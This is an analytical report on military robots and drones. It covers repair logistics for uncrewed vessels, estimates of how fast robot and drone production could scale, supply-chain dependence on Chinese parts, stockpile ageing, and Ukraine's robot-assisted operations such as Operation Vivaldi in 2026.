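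The MQ-9, a large American surveillance and strike drone, is the most quoted example for the view that uncrewed aircraft need more people than crewed ones. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in military technology, says it takes over 180 people per aircraft, including pilots, sensor operators, launch crews and analysts. That number probably covers a patrol that keeps one aircraft overhead day and night, which takes several aircraft in rotation. Many of the 180 study the video, and an army would need them even if the camera were on a crewed aircraft. The MQ-9 is therefore good evidence that removing the pilot from the cockpit saves few people, but weaker evidence that it increases the number needed.

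The US Navy's attempt to run ships with smaller crews by automating more of the work is a more worrying precedent. The automated systems didn't work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy had to put sailors back on board, according to a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit quoted by a16z.

The argument that robots lighten the logistics burden rests mostly on the food, beds and medical care they don't need. According to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*, soldiers who once fought as infantry can become operators, engineers and technicians outside the most dangerous zone. This reduces casualties even if it doesn't reduce the number of soldiers.

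Robots save labour in carrying supplies only where pickups can't get through. Moving the example force's 200 tonnes on foot would take about 10,000 porters, each making one exhausting round trip a day, compared with 1,650 people for the robotic force. Pickups could move the same load in about 200 hour-long journeys with perhaps 50 drivers.

| Machine | Support it needs | Compared with the crewed alternative |
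|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | A launch crew and a new drone and battery for each flight; no repair afterwards | Little upkeep per machine, but a huge flow of replacements |
| Supply robot | About one person per robot, by the estimate above | Much less labour than porters, much more than pickups |
| Large surveillance drone | Over 180 people, by a16z's figure | Probably about the same |
| Large uncrewed vessel | Technicians, parts and a port | Far fewer people aboard, but much the same wear on the machinery |

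Stored machines need people too. Johnson points out that if war comes later than expected, systems may sit idle for years, and that crews who never use them in peacetime will not trust them in a crisis. The inspection labour is manageable, since checking 500,000 stored ground robots once a year, at four hours each, would take about 1,100 technicians. Replacing aged batteries and outdated radios would cost more. If a state skipped this work, many of its robots might not start when war began.

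### Repairs far from home

Ukraine's workshops are a short drive behind the front and in their own country. A navy with uncrewed vessels across the Pacific has neither advantage. *Broken Drone, Far from Home* (Justice, 2026) opens with an imagined crisis in 2028. An underwater vehicle in the Banda Sea, in eastern Indonesia, reports a fault and has to return to Yokosuka in Japan, 3,000 miles and 15 days away. A surface vessel needs a new oil filter and goes to Singapore, where the technicians need visas and the parts sit in customs for weeks. While both vessels are away, a Chinese aircraft carrier slips through the gap they left.

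The availability formula shows how distance to a repair port affects the number of vehicles needed. Suppose the underwater vehicle works for 30 days between faults and each repair takes five days. If the voyage to port takes 15 days each way, the vehicle is out of use for 35 days and its availability is 46%. If a suitable port is 300 miles away, the voyage takes a day and a half each way and availability rises to 79%. Keeping ten vehicles on station would take 22 vehicles with the distant port and 13 with the closer one. According to a16z, the Navy expected to pay about $4.3 billion for 21 uncrewed surface and undersea vehicles, or just over $200 million each. At that price, needing nine fewer vehicles would save about $1.8 billion, minus the cost of setting up the closer port.

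Uncrewed vessels need a port often because they have nobody aboard to maintain them or fix faults, according to Dan Justice, a US Navy officer on a fellowship at the research organisation RAND. Salt water corrodes steel, barnacles and algae slow the vessel, seals wear out, and the metal blocks that corrode in place of the ship need replacing. Sailors on a crewed warship do much of this maintenance under way and fix faults as they appear.

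Johnson cites GAO figures that show how much sailors have to fix. From 2011 to 2021, the Navy's Arleigh Burke-class destroyers averaged 23 severe equipment failures per ship each year, or one every 16 days. An uncrewed vessel is much simpler, but even if it failed only a tenth as often, it would have a 43% chance of at least one severe failure during a 90-day deployment.

Uncrewed vessels are smaller and sit higher in the water than a destroyer, so they can use harbours that big warships cannot. They also need no food, lodging or waste removal for a crew of 300. Justice thinks the Navy should spread its repairs over many small ports, such as Cairns in Australia and Lombrum in Papua New Guinea, because an enemy could attack large bases like Guam and Yokosuka. Ukraine, for example, has struck Russian naval repair yards.

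Legal problems are harder to solve with money. The United States holds that its uncrewed vessels have the same immunity as its warships, but other countries disagree. Island states such as Indonesia could refuse them the passage that a destroyer would get, or insist on a local pilot even though the ship has no bridge. Customs officers could also board a vessel, since there is no crew to object. Lithium batteries count as hazardous cargo when technicians bring them into a country. A navy can settle most of these issues with host governments beforehand, but probably not if it starts only a week before a war.

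Justice compares two ways to staff repairs. Squadrons of sailors could work in a war zone but would need new schools and career paths. Contractors would cost less to set up but might leave the Navy dependent on manufacturers that restrict repairs. He favours a mixture, with contractors running small depots near likely ports and sailors flying in when a vessel arrives. Companies may not be eager for this work. According to a16z, Boeing built the Navy's extra-large undersea vehicle but did not bid for the follow-on contract to operate and maintain it.

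Machines may take over some of the work of servicing other machines. The uncrewed ship Defiant has demonstrated automated refuelling at sea. The venture capital firm a16z wants Congress to pay for ports where robots launch, recover and reload other robots, and it would profit if its start-ups built them. Sea Hunter, an earlier uncrewed ship, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, although people from an escort vessel briefly went aboard to check its propulsion. The Navy wants 39 uncrewed surface vessels in service in 2027, and sending an escort with each would defeat much of the purpose of operating them without crews.

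## Building replacements: factories, components and suppliers

Workshops can repair broken robots, but factories must replace the 50 that the example force loses each day, or 18,250 a year. Ukraine already buys more than that. It planned to order 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026 and had contracted for just over 22,000 by late July.

If all 22,000 arrive, they would replace the example force's losses for 440 days. At a loss rate of 10% they would last 220 days, and at the Kupiansk rate only 66 to 88. A country at war can therefore buy enough robots for an ordinary sector, provided it doesn't have to fight everywhere as it does around Kupiansk.

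A force 100 times as large would lose about 1.8 million robots a year. Ukraine's 2026 orders run at about 38,000 a year, so output would have to grow nearly fiftyfold, or double between five and six times. Those orders are about 2.5 times the 15,000 robots delivered in 2025, which would mean doubling every nine months. At that pace, Ukraine would need a little over four years to reach the required output.

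### How fast robot output can grow

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate world robot output in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its doubling times cover 2022 to 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
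| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so none of these rows covers a vehicle that carries 200 kg through mud. The humanoid trend is also a poor guide because it starts from a tiny base. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work.

To estimate how a sudden surge in demand would affect production, Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after earlier surges. American fighter aircraft output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 2.2 times. Yearly growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold, an acceleration of 1.4 times. Applying that range to today's trends, they estimate that production of drones, robot arms and wheeled robots could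 double every 10 to 16 months, and that of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months.

The range depends on which cases count as comparable. American synthetic rubber went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, far above the range, although the industry took four years to build. World output of FPV drones accelerated by only about 1.2 times after Russia's invasion, below the range. This is the only case involving robots, but a world total probably understates what one determined country can do.

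Building new factories delays any surge in production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China regardless of cost, and more usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Western firms can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Drone production is less constrained because small workshops can assemble drones.

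The supply of gearboxes also limits how many humanoids can be built. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. The fairly basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones, two common designs. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Elaborate hands could triple the number of gearboxes per robot, which would cut the limit to about 170,000 humanoids a year.

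This limit will rise, since gearbox factories are much simpler than chip factories and Chinese firms are investing heavily. Current plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, and a surge in demand might increase it 10 to 30 times. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They consider 100 to 200 million drones achievable. They assume that people run the factories, with no robots building robots and no superintelligent AI in charge.

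### Faster estimates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reaches much larger numbers by estimating what the car industry could make. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that half of this capacity could be converted to making 80 kg humanoids. That gives about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion and thinks could be reached in perhaps under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled annually, though he guesses that superintelligent AI could speed up this growth 2 to 10 times.

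Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks how fast robots could multiply once AI controls them as well as people control their own bodies. It makes two rough estimates:

- American manufacturing uses about two dollars' worth of physical capital for every dollar of value it adds in a year. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year or less.
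- A humanoid that costs $100,000 and works day and night could do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and the extra cost of building them quickly stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering brings it back to about one.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and elsewhere in it puts the first doublings at "a few years".

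The third estimate covers the whole economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Such an economy could reinvest nearly everything because it would no longer run out of workers. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* lowers the doubling time to four to eight months by allowing for cheaper and shorter-lived equipment.

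Binder also argues that such an economy would start slowly, because today's industry has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build many more. Overall output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People run the factories; demand surges at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, plausibly 5–10 million |
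| Todd | Robots can do most physical jobs; car factories switch to making them | About a billion a year, perhaps within five years |
| Forethought | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Robots and the machines that make them double in about a year |
| Binder | AI does all the work; the economy reinvests nearly all its output | Output doubles about yearly, after a first doubling that takes several years |

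The estimated doubling times conflict less than the table suggests. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to between 1.5 and 3 million in 2030 means doubling every eight or nine months, faster than Forethought's rate. A new product can grow this quickly because it draws on existing steel, motors and workers. Forethought and Binder estimate how fast all of industry, including power stations, could copy itself. That rate limits robot production only once robots are a large part of the economy.

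Production of the first few million robots, then, depends on how easily existing industry can switch to making them. Todd measures this by weight, though he allows that one part might be the bottleneck. Denain and Rivière look at the scarcest part. A billion humanoids of the design in their calculation would need 6 billion planetary gearboxes a year, 2,000 times current output, and a car factory can't make those without new machinery. Todd's estimate of a billion within five years therefore looks very optimistic for humanoids.

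Todd's method works much better for ground robots, which need no precision joints. The larger force would lose 1.8 million of them a year, weighing about 550,000 tonnes in total. At Todd's 50% conversion rate, replacing them would take the capacity that now makes 730,000 cars, or 0.8% of the world total. China makes about a third of the world's cars, so it would need to convert less than 3% of its car industry. Todd also assumes that costs fall by 20% each time output doubles, as they have for solar panels. At that rate, raising output to fifty times Ukraine's would cut the price of a robot from $24,000 to about $7,000, and replacing a year's losses would cost around $13 billion.

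A large car-making country could probably build a huge fleet of ground robots within a year or two of deciding to. It would need a proven design first, and rivals would have a good chance of noticing when its car plants started making military vehicles.

If Binder is right, a lead in automating industry would matter even more than a lead in robots. He points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. One person replying to *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* suggests that advanced chip factories might be the main obstacle to such growth because they are very hard to build, but still expects growth to be fast.

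### Ukraine's record with drones

Ukraine is the best test of these growth rates. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, according to Molloy, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, a 900-fold increase in three years. The increase is so large mostly because output started very low. Output roughly doubled from 2.2 million drones in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025, according to *Drone tech evolves every 3-6 months, leaving Europe buying outpaced systems* (Kiorri, 2026).

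Estimates for 2026 vary:

- Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026) gives about 7 million drones of all types.
- Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put it at 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone, as Charter 97's *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов* (2026) reports.
- President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.

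Politicians tend to quote capacity and targets, so Meduza's lower figure is probably closer to what factories will deliver. Growth from 4.5 million to between 7 and 9 million means doubling every 12 to 19 months. This is close to Denain and Rivière's 10 to 16 months for a mature product in wartime, which suggests that the period of fastest growth is over.

Purchases have grown faster than that. By October, the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The headline refers to production, but these figures cover only one buyer. If the agency bought drones that units or charities used to buy themselves, its deliveries could nearly quadruple while production grew much less.

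Meduza, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says many small Ukrainian manufacturers are competing for the same money, skilled workers have gone abroad or to the front, and landlords don't want tenants that Russia might strike with missiles. Some companies are therefore expanding elsewhere. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened a headquarters and factory in Estonia. Money may be the easiest of these problems to fix, since Powers reports that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused in October. A rich country at peace would have fewer of these problems but would also lack Ukraine's urgency.

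### Why Russian launches levelled off

Russia's long-range drones seemed to reach a ceiling in late 2025. Monthly launches rose from 2,599 in January to 6,297 in July, according to Ukrainian air force figures that CEPA, a Washington think tank, compiled. They then stayed between about 5,100 and 5,700 from September to December. Observers gave four explanations:

- The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* suggested that factories had reached their limit or that essential components were scarce.
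- CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* described a mature rhythm of production and launches, with no problem implied.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence blamed the weather for the small dip in October, as *Russia Cuts Drone Attacks, But Ukraine Is Still Fighting Off Thousands* reported.
- Re: Russia, an analysis website, pointed to launch sites, of which Russia had seven in early 2025.

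Re: Russia found that Russian drone launches rose from a plateau of around 180 a day in early 2026 to 240 in March and April, but could not determine whether Russia was making more drones or using up a reserve. A reserve could account for the rise. If Russia made 200 drones a day from September to February and launched 180, it would have put aside about 3,600. If it then launched 240 a day while still making 200, the reserve would have run out in three months, by the end of May.

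Launches did slow in June, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drone barrages slowed in June. Its bombers are worn out* gives a different possible reason, that factories were switching to jet-powered models. Ukraine's military intelligence later estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the 2026 launch rate about 50% above the 2025 plateau, more than a small reserve could support for long.

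Higher output is therefore the more likely explanation for 2026 as a whole, and the "ceiling" of late 2025 was at most a pause. Launch counts also measure production only loosely, because an air force can save drones for a big raid and because the counts include decoys, which made up 2,066 of the 5,131 drones launched in December.

### The parts that can stop production

A drone factory can hire assemblers within weeks, but it cannot quickly replace a supplier of magnets. RUSI (2025) examined chips, motors and sensors as the critical components of small multirotor drones. The table adds batteries, magnets and optical fibre. The countries it lists come from rough public estimates.

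| Part | Who makes most of it | Why it is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | China | Few other countries make fast-discharging cells cheaply |
| Rare-earth magnets for motors | China, about 90% | China also refines most of the raw material |
| Motors | China | Other countries can make them, but at a higher price |
| Chips | Taiwan, China, the United States and others | Drones mostly use older types; onboard AI needs better ones |
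| Thermal sensors and lenses | China; some in Europe and the United States | Lenses need germanium, which China has in abundance |
| Optical fibre | China, more than half | Drones need thin fibre that tolerates tight bends |

World supply of most of these parts is ample. Denain and Rivière put global battery output at 2 billion kWh a year, and 7 million FPV drones would use about 0.05% of that. World fibre production is about 500 million km a year by rough public estimates, so a million drones with 20 km each would need 4% of it, though a much larger share of the bend-resistant kind. A shortage is more likely to come from a supplier's decision than from a lack of factories.

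China has restricted exports several times since 2023. One person told the Kyiv Independent that before then anybody could order germanium from China online, without export controls, and receive it two weeks later. In 2024 China cut off battery exports to Skydio, an American drone maker that had worked with Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries, CEPA reports. In October 2025 China announced broad new restrictions on exports that involve its rare earths. *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, warned that these might ground Ukraine's drones. A month later China suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States, but it still required the export licences for magnets that it had introduced that April.

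Also in October 2025, a Ukrainian industry figure said that China had closed the supply routes through the Baltic states and Poland. Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route* concluded that Ukraine's ability to strike deep inside Russia would last only for a limited time. A year later Ukraine was making more drones than ever. According to Kullab's (2026) Associated Press report, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, Chinese controls have so far caused delays, higher prices and a trade through middlemen. This is only partly reassuring, because China has never tried to stop the trade completely.

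### How far each country has replaced Chinese parts

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing Chinese drone parts, and has done so in the hardest conditions. Kullab reports that nearly 90% of its imported drone parts came directly from China at the start of 2024, but only 28% in the first eight months of 2026. These figures overstate the change, because parts that arrive from Poland or the Czech Republic were very likely made in China. The drone maker Vyriy says that 70–80% of its components are now Ukrainian, whereas nearly 90% were Chinese three years ago. Its suppliers probably still depend on China further up the supply chain, since Ukraine assembles batteries from imported cells and motors from imported magnets.

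Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut output by a similar amount. A 60% cut from 7 million drones a year would leave 2.8 million, or about 7,700 a day, fewer than the 9,000 Ukraine uses. DroneXL (2026) lists a Chinese motor at around $70 and a Ukrainian one at about $150. At Ukraine's rate of use, Ukrainian motors would add about $260 million a year if those prices are for a set of four, or about $1 billion if they are for single motors.

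Thermal cameras, which let drones find targets at night, are the biggest gap. Andrii Taganskyi of the camera developer Odd Systems told Kullab that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and Ukraine needs around 4 million. He said Chinese parts may be only 5% of a camera, but it can't be built without them. The EU let Ukraine spend part of a €5.9 billion payment for drones on Chinese components that Europe doesn't make enough of, according to Euromaidan Press' *Brussels let Ukraine spend EU defense funds on Chinese drone components*.

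Russia depends on China even more, experts told Kullab, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. Its long-range drones still need foreign engines, fuel pumps, navigation systems and chips, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026). The Geran-4, one of the new jet models, uses engines from the Chinese company Telefly. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators have also found Taiwanese and American parts in the wreckage of jet drones. Sanctions haven't kept small electronics out of Russia, much as Chinese controls haven't kept them out of Ukraine. Russia has less to fear from Beijing than Ukraine does, and Zelensky told the Associated Press that China leans slightly towards Russia, which "means a lot" for a country of its size. Russia's reliance on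 imported optical fibre is not entirely by choice, since its only fibre factory, in Saransk, reportedly stopped production after Ukrainian drones struck it in 2025.

The United States makes far fewer drones than either, so it has had less to replace. CEPA found that even manufacturers on the Pentagon's list of approved drones used Chinese sensors, motors and circuit-board assembly. Analysts cited by CEPA estimate that the United States would need at least five years to build enough capacity to meet military demand for lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are durable and inexpensive. Ukrainian manufacturers might help. Two Ukrainian companies whose drones contain no Chinese components have won places in the Pentagon programme that aims for 300,000 attack drones, according to Defence24. DroneXL cautions that "China-free" is more a goal than a fact, because the raw materials often come from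 China.

Anyone who claims that a state could suddenly field a vast robotic force should be able to say where it would get the magnets and battery cells. The answer is easy for China. The United States could probably afford almost any price, but for the next few years it might not be able to buy enough of these parts during a war with China.

### Why stockpiles age

Drones lose value quickly in storage, which limits how far a state can avoid the problem by building its force years in advance. Kiorri reports that drone technology becomes outdated every three to six months. Molloy found that FPV drones in 2023 mostly used two radio bands, 868 and 915 megahertz, and that by 2025 pilots had spread out across 300 to 1,200 megahertz to escape jamming. A drone stored since 2023 would still have good motors and a sound frame, but its radio would use the bands that jammers have covered longest.

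The stock equation also applies here, with obsolescence in place of enemy fire. A country that makes 300,000 drones a year, each useful for six months, never has more than 150,000 that are up to date. Ukraine would use that many in 17 days. To keep a million up-to-date drones in store, a country would have to make 2 million a year and replace or refit them all every six months.

Six months may be too pessimistic for a country at peace. An enemy improves its jammers against the drones it encounters, so it cannot tune them to a design that has never left the warehouse. Fibre-optic drones and those with terminal guidance are also less vulnerable to new jammers. A secret stockpile could therefore do a lot of damage in the first weeks of a war, before the enemy adapts. However, drones that have never been flown against a real jammer may fail in ways nobody has discovered.

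Ground robots age more slowly, since wheels and motors don't go out of date in months. If a robot stays useful for three years with new software and radios, keeping a fleet of 500,000 at the same size in peacetime takes about 167,000 new robots a year, over four times Ukraine's 2026 rate of orders.

Batteries also wear out in storage. By rough public figures, a lithium-ion cell kept cool and about half charged loses roughly 4% of its capacity a year, so it keeps about 85% after four years. One kept fully charged at room temperature loses nearer 20% a year and keeps about 41%. Keeping robots ready to leave at an hour's notice means keeping them charged, which wears out their batteries much sooner. Replacing the packs in 500,000 robots with 10 kWh each would take 5 GWh of cells, only 0.25% of a year's world output.

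The cheaper approach is to store the parts that last, such as frames, motors and magnets, and add radios and battery cells shortly before use. If one worker can finish ten drones a day, 5,000 workers could assemble a million drones from stored parts in 20 days. The radios and cells would have to arrive during those 20 days, and most countries would get the cells from China.

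## What robot-led attacks achieved in Ukraine, and how Russia answered

Factories and stockpiles determine the size of a robotic force, but its effect on the balance of power depends on what it can win in battle. Ukraine has used robots to attack Russian forces since late 2024, and Russia has many robots of its own.

### Attacks without infantry

The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard carried out the first well-known robot-led attack in December 2024, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. According to rough public accounts, it sent dozens of ground robots and aerial drones against Russian positions, with no infantry. Some of the robots fired machine guns and others laid or cleared mines. Reliable figures for the length of the fight and the number of robots lost are hard to find. The front near Lyptsi hardly moved in the following months.

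In spring 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had, for the first time, taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops rescue civilians using ground drone* (2026). If that was a first, the earlier Khartiia attack had hit the enemy but had not captured the ground by itself. RBC-Ukraine also describes a smaller fight in Kupiansk, where a Khartiia Corps regiment used robots to kill Russian soldiers who had occupied a house.

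In July 2026 Ukraine tried flying robots past the kill zone instead of driving them across it. Russian footage showed a heavy bomber drone carrying a ground robot into action. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, describes this as apparently the first all-robot air assault. The robots carried explosives and blew themselves up behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Is Back for Season 2*. Heavy drones lift 15 to 40 kg, so the largest robot they can carry is about the size of the 35 kg Plastun. A robot that small suits a surprise raid on a bunker or command post but can't hold ground for long.

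Ukraine reportedly landed another robot from an uncrewed boat that month. A boat can carry a much heavier machine, but it needs a coast or a river. Keeping the robot running is harder than landing it, because an armed robot needs fresh batteries about every two days and would soon run out of power without a second delivery.

The largest of these attacks failed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in early November that Russian drones had stopped the robots. At the typical price, 28 ground robots cost $672,000, and armed ones probably cost more. If the Russians used five FPV drones per robot at about $500 each, they spent $70,000. Even at 20 drones per robot, they would have spent only $280,000. If each robot has its own driver, 28 robots also need 28 video links, which may be too many for a short stretch of front.

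Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine makes so many ground robots that a later attack of the same size could succeed. But Russia makes about two million FPV drones a year, so the defender has the advantage on numbers alone. A later attack would have a much better chance if Ukraine dealt with the Russian drone crews first, as it did in Operation Vivaldi.

### What Operation Vivaldi gained

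Vivaldi was a counteroffensive near Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. Ukraine's Third Army Corps carried it out, mainly with the 3rd Assault Brigade and three other brigades, to stop Russian armies from encircling Sloviansk and Kramatorsk from the north. On 19 March 2026 the corps had stopped what it called Russia's largest mechanised attempt to break through in that area, an attack in seven directions, according to Kohanets in *Third Army Corps Stops Russia’s Biggest Breakthrough Attempt Near Lyman, Video*.

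Axe dates the operation from March to October, but in mid-October *Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive* (Axe, 2026) described it as five months old, so the March date probably includes preparation. The corps kept the operation quiet and then announced its four phases within a month. The table combines the areas the corps reported with figures from two other sources. *Operation Vivaldi* (Revishvili, 2026) splits the first phase into two kinds of gain, and UNITED24 Media splits the total after two phases.

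| Phase | Area reported | What the area includes | Main places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 sq km | About 75 cleared of infiltrators, just over 10 taken back from Russian occupation | Serednie, Novoselivka, Yarova |
| 2 | 40 sq km | Nearly all taken back from occupation | Shandryholove, Derylove, Drobysheve |
| 3 | 51 sq km | A mixture | Nove, Ridkodub, Katerynivka |
| 4 | 101 sq km | Probably a mixture | Zelena Dolyna, Lypove, Kolodiazi |
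| Total | 277 sq km | At least 50 and at most about 200 taken back from occupation | 16 settlements |

Infiltrators are small groups of Russian soldiers who slip between thinly held Ukrainian positions and hide there. Clearing them out restores control of ground that Russia had entered but not really held. The total of 277 square kilometres therefore combines territory retaken from Russia with ground cleared of infiltrators. Revishvili (2026), in *Ukraine’s Biggest Military Success of 2026*, treats all 277 as territory that Ukraine had lost, with several hundred more cleared of infiltrators. That is hard to reconcile with the corps' running totals, which already included the 75 square kilometres cleared of infiltrators.

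Axe's November article gives the smaller figure, about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres), without defining it. It is close to the first phase's total of 85 square kilometres, which Mukhina (2026) also gives in *Ukraine’s Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman*. Axe may have used an early subtotal for the whole operation or a stricter map. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Vivaldi Reclaimed 277 Square Kilometers and 16 Settlements* (2026), DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, confirmed several of the captured villages but gave no overall area.

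By rough public estimates, Russia holds about 116,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, so even the largest count of the area gained is a quarter of one percent of that. The location mattered much more than the area. According to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026), ISW judged that the operation removed the Russian bulge north and northwest of Lyman, from which Russia had planned to encircle Sloviansk. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said Russia also had to move troops, which eased pressure near Kupiansk.

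Progress on the ground was slow. The fight for Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres, lasted more than a month.

The corps claims about 8,000 Russian losses and 270 prisoners. Revishvili writes that all 8,000 were killed, but the corps's earlier totals (3,000 after two phases and 5,000 after three) combined killed and wounded, so the 8,000 probably does too. Ukraine's losses are secret. Sergii Galchenko, a battalion commander, said that antipersonnel mines caused 80% of the Ukrainian casualties, but he did not give a total.

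### Why observers disagree about the credit

In Vivaldi, robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers (Axe, 2026, *Armored assaults aren’t dead*). In *Must-read* (Revishvili, 2026), Biletskyi says the corps turned old Soviet armoured personnel carriers into remote-controlled bombs for use against the strongest Russian positions. Such a vehicle can carry far more explosive than a ground robot weighing a few hundred kilograms, and it is cheap for an army that has old vehicles in storage.

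Soldiers still had to ride in on armoured vehicles and hold the ground the robots had opened, so Axe gives the infantry most of the credit. Small teams on foot also moved behind Russian lines under drone cover. A military intelligence soldier told Mukhina that driving out dug-in Russians was the hardest task, because well-placed defenders can spot a group crossing open ground and fight it from a distance.

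Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots*, considers targeting the most important factor. Corps reconnaissance mapped Russian command posts, and Biletskyi personally ordered strikes on them to disrupt Russian command and communications. Crewed Ukrainian aircraft had also been bombing targets behind the front for months before the ground attacks began. Biletskyi stresses deception. Russian commanders expected the main attack further west and used up their reserves on counterattacks there, while his troops took Nove, where the high ground dominates the area.

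Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. ISW read this as a sign of Ukrainian drone superiority, according to *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia’s drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026). The corps says it hit 68,000 Russian drones during the operation, about 450 a day over five months. It also says it hit 1,800 artillery pieces, of which only about a fifth were complete losses. The rest returned to use after hours or months, which may have been long enough for the Ukrainian advance.

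These accounts mostly describe different steps in the same process. Strikes on drone crews, command posts and guns made the approach survivable, robots opened the way through mines and bunkers, and infantry occupied the ground. Each step depended on the others, so dividing the credit by percentages would mean little. Much of the disagreement also comes from how "robot" is defined. Robots did most of the surveillance and much of the killing if the term includes aerial drones, but ground robots alone played a useful supporting role.

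Nobody ran the same attack without ground robots, so their contribution is hard to measure. The closest comparison is the November attack, in which 28 robots advanced without soldiers and Russian drones defeated them. Conditions were different, but the result fits the view that ground robots need support from the rest of the force. Mines caused most of the casualties Galchenko described, even though mine clearance is one of the best jobs for a robot.

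### The front in 2026

Vivaldi was part of a wider change that year. Most of the figures below come from ISW's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign* (2026), published in June. The October figures come from Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which republishes ISW's work, and the November figure is the ISW one that Smart and Pfarrer relayed. A minus sign means that Russia lost ground.

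| Period | Net Russian gain per day |
|---|---|
| January–April 2025 | 9.8 sq km |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 sq km |
| January–April 2026 | 2.9 sq km |
| April 2026 alone | −3.9 sq km |
| October 2026 | −0.9 sq km |
| November 2026 | About 0.7 sq km |

If the April figure uses the same definition as the four-month average, Russia gained about 5 square kilometres a day from January to March, then had a net loss in April. Including areas that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated, the average gain from 1 January to 21 May was 4.6 square kilometres a day. Including those areas also raises Russia's net loss in October from 27 square kilometres to 76.

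This was a large change in momentum, and ending the advance matters a great deal to both countries, but it changed the map little because the front moved slowly even in Russia's good year. At 13.2 square kilometres a day, Russia would take about 4,800 square kilometres in a year, or 0.8% of Ukraine.

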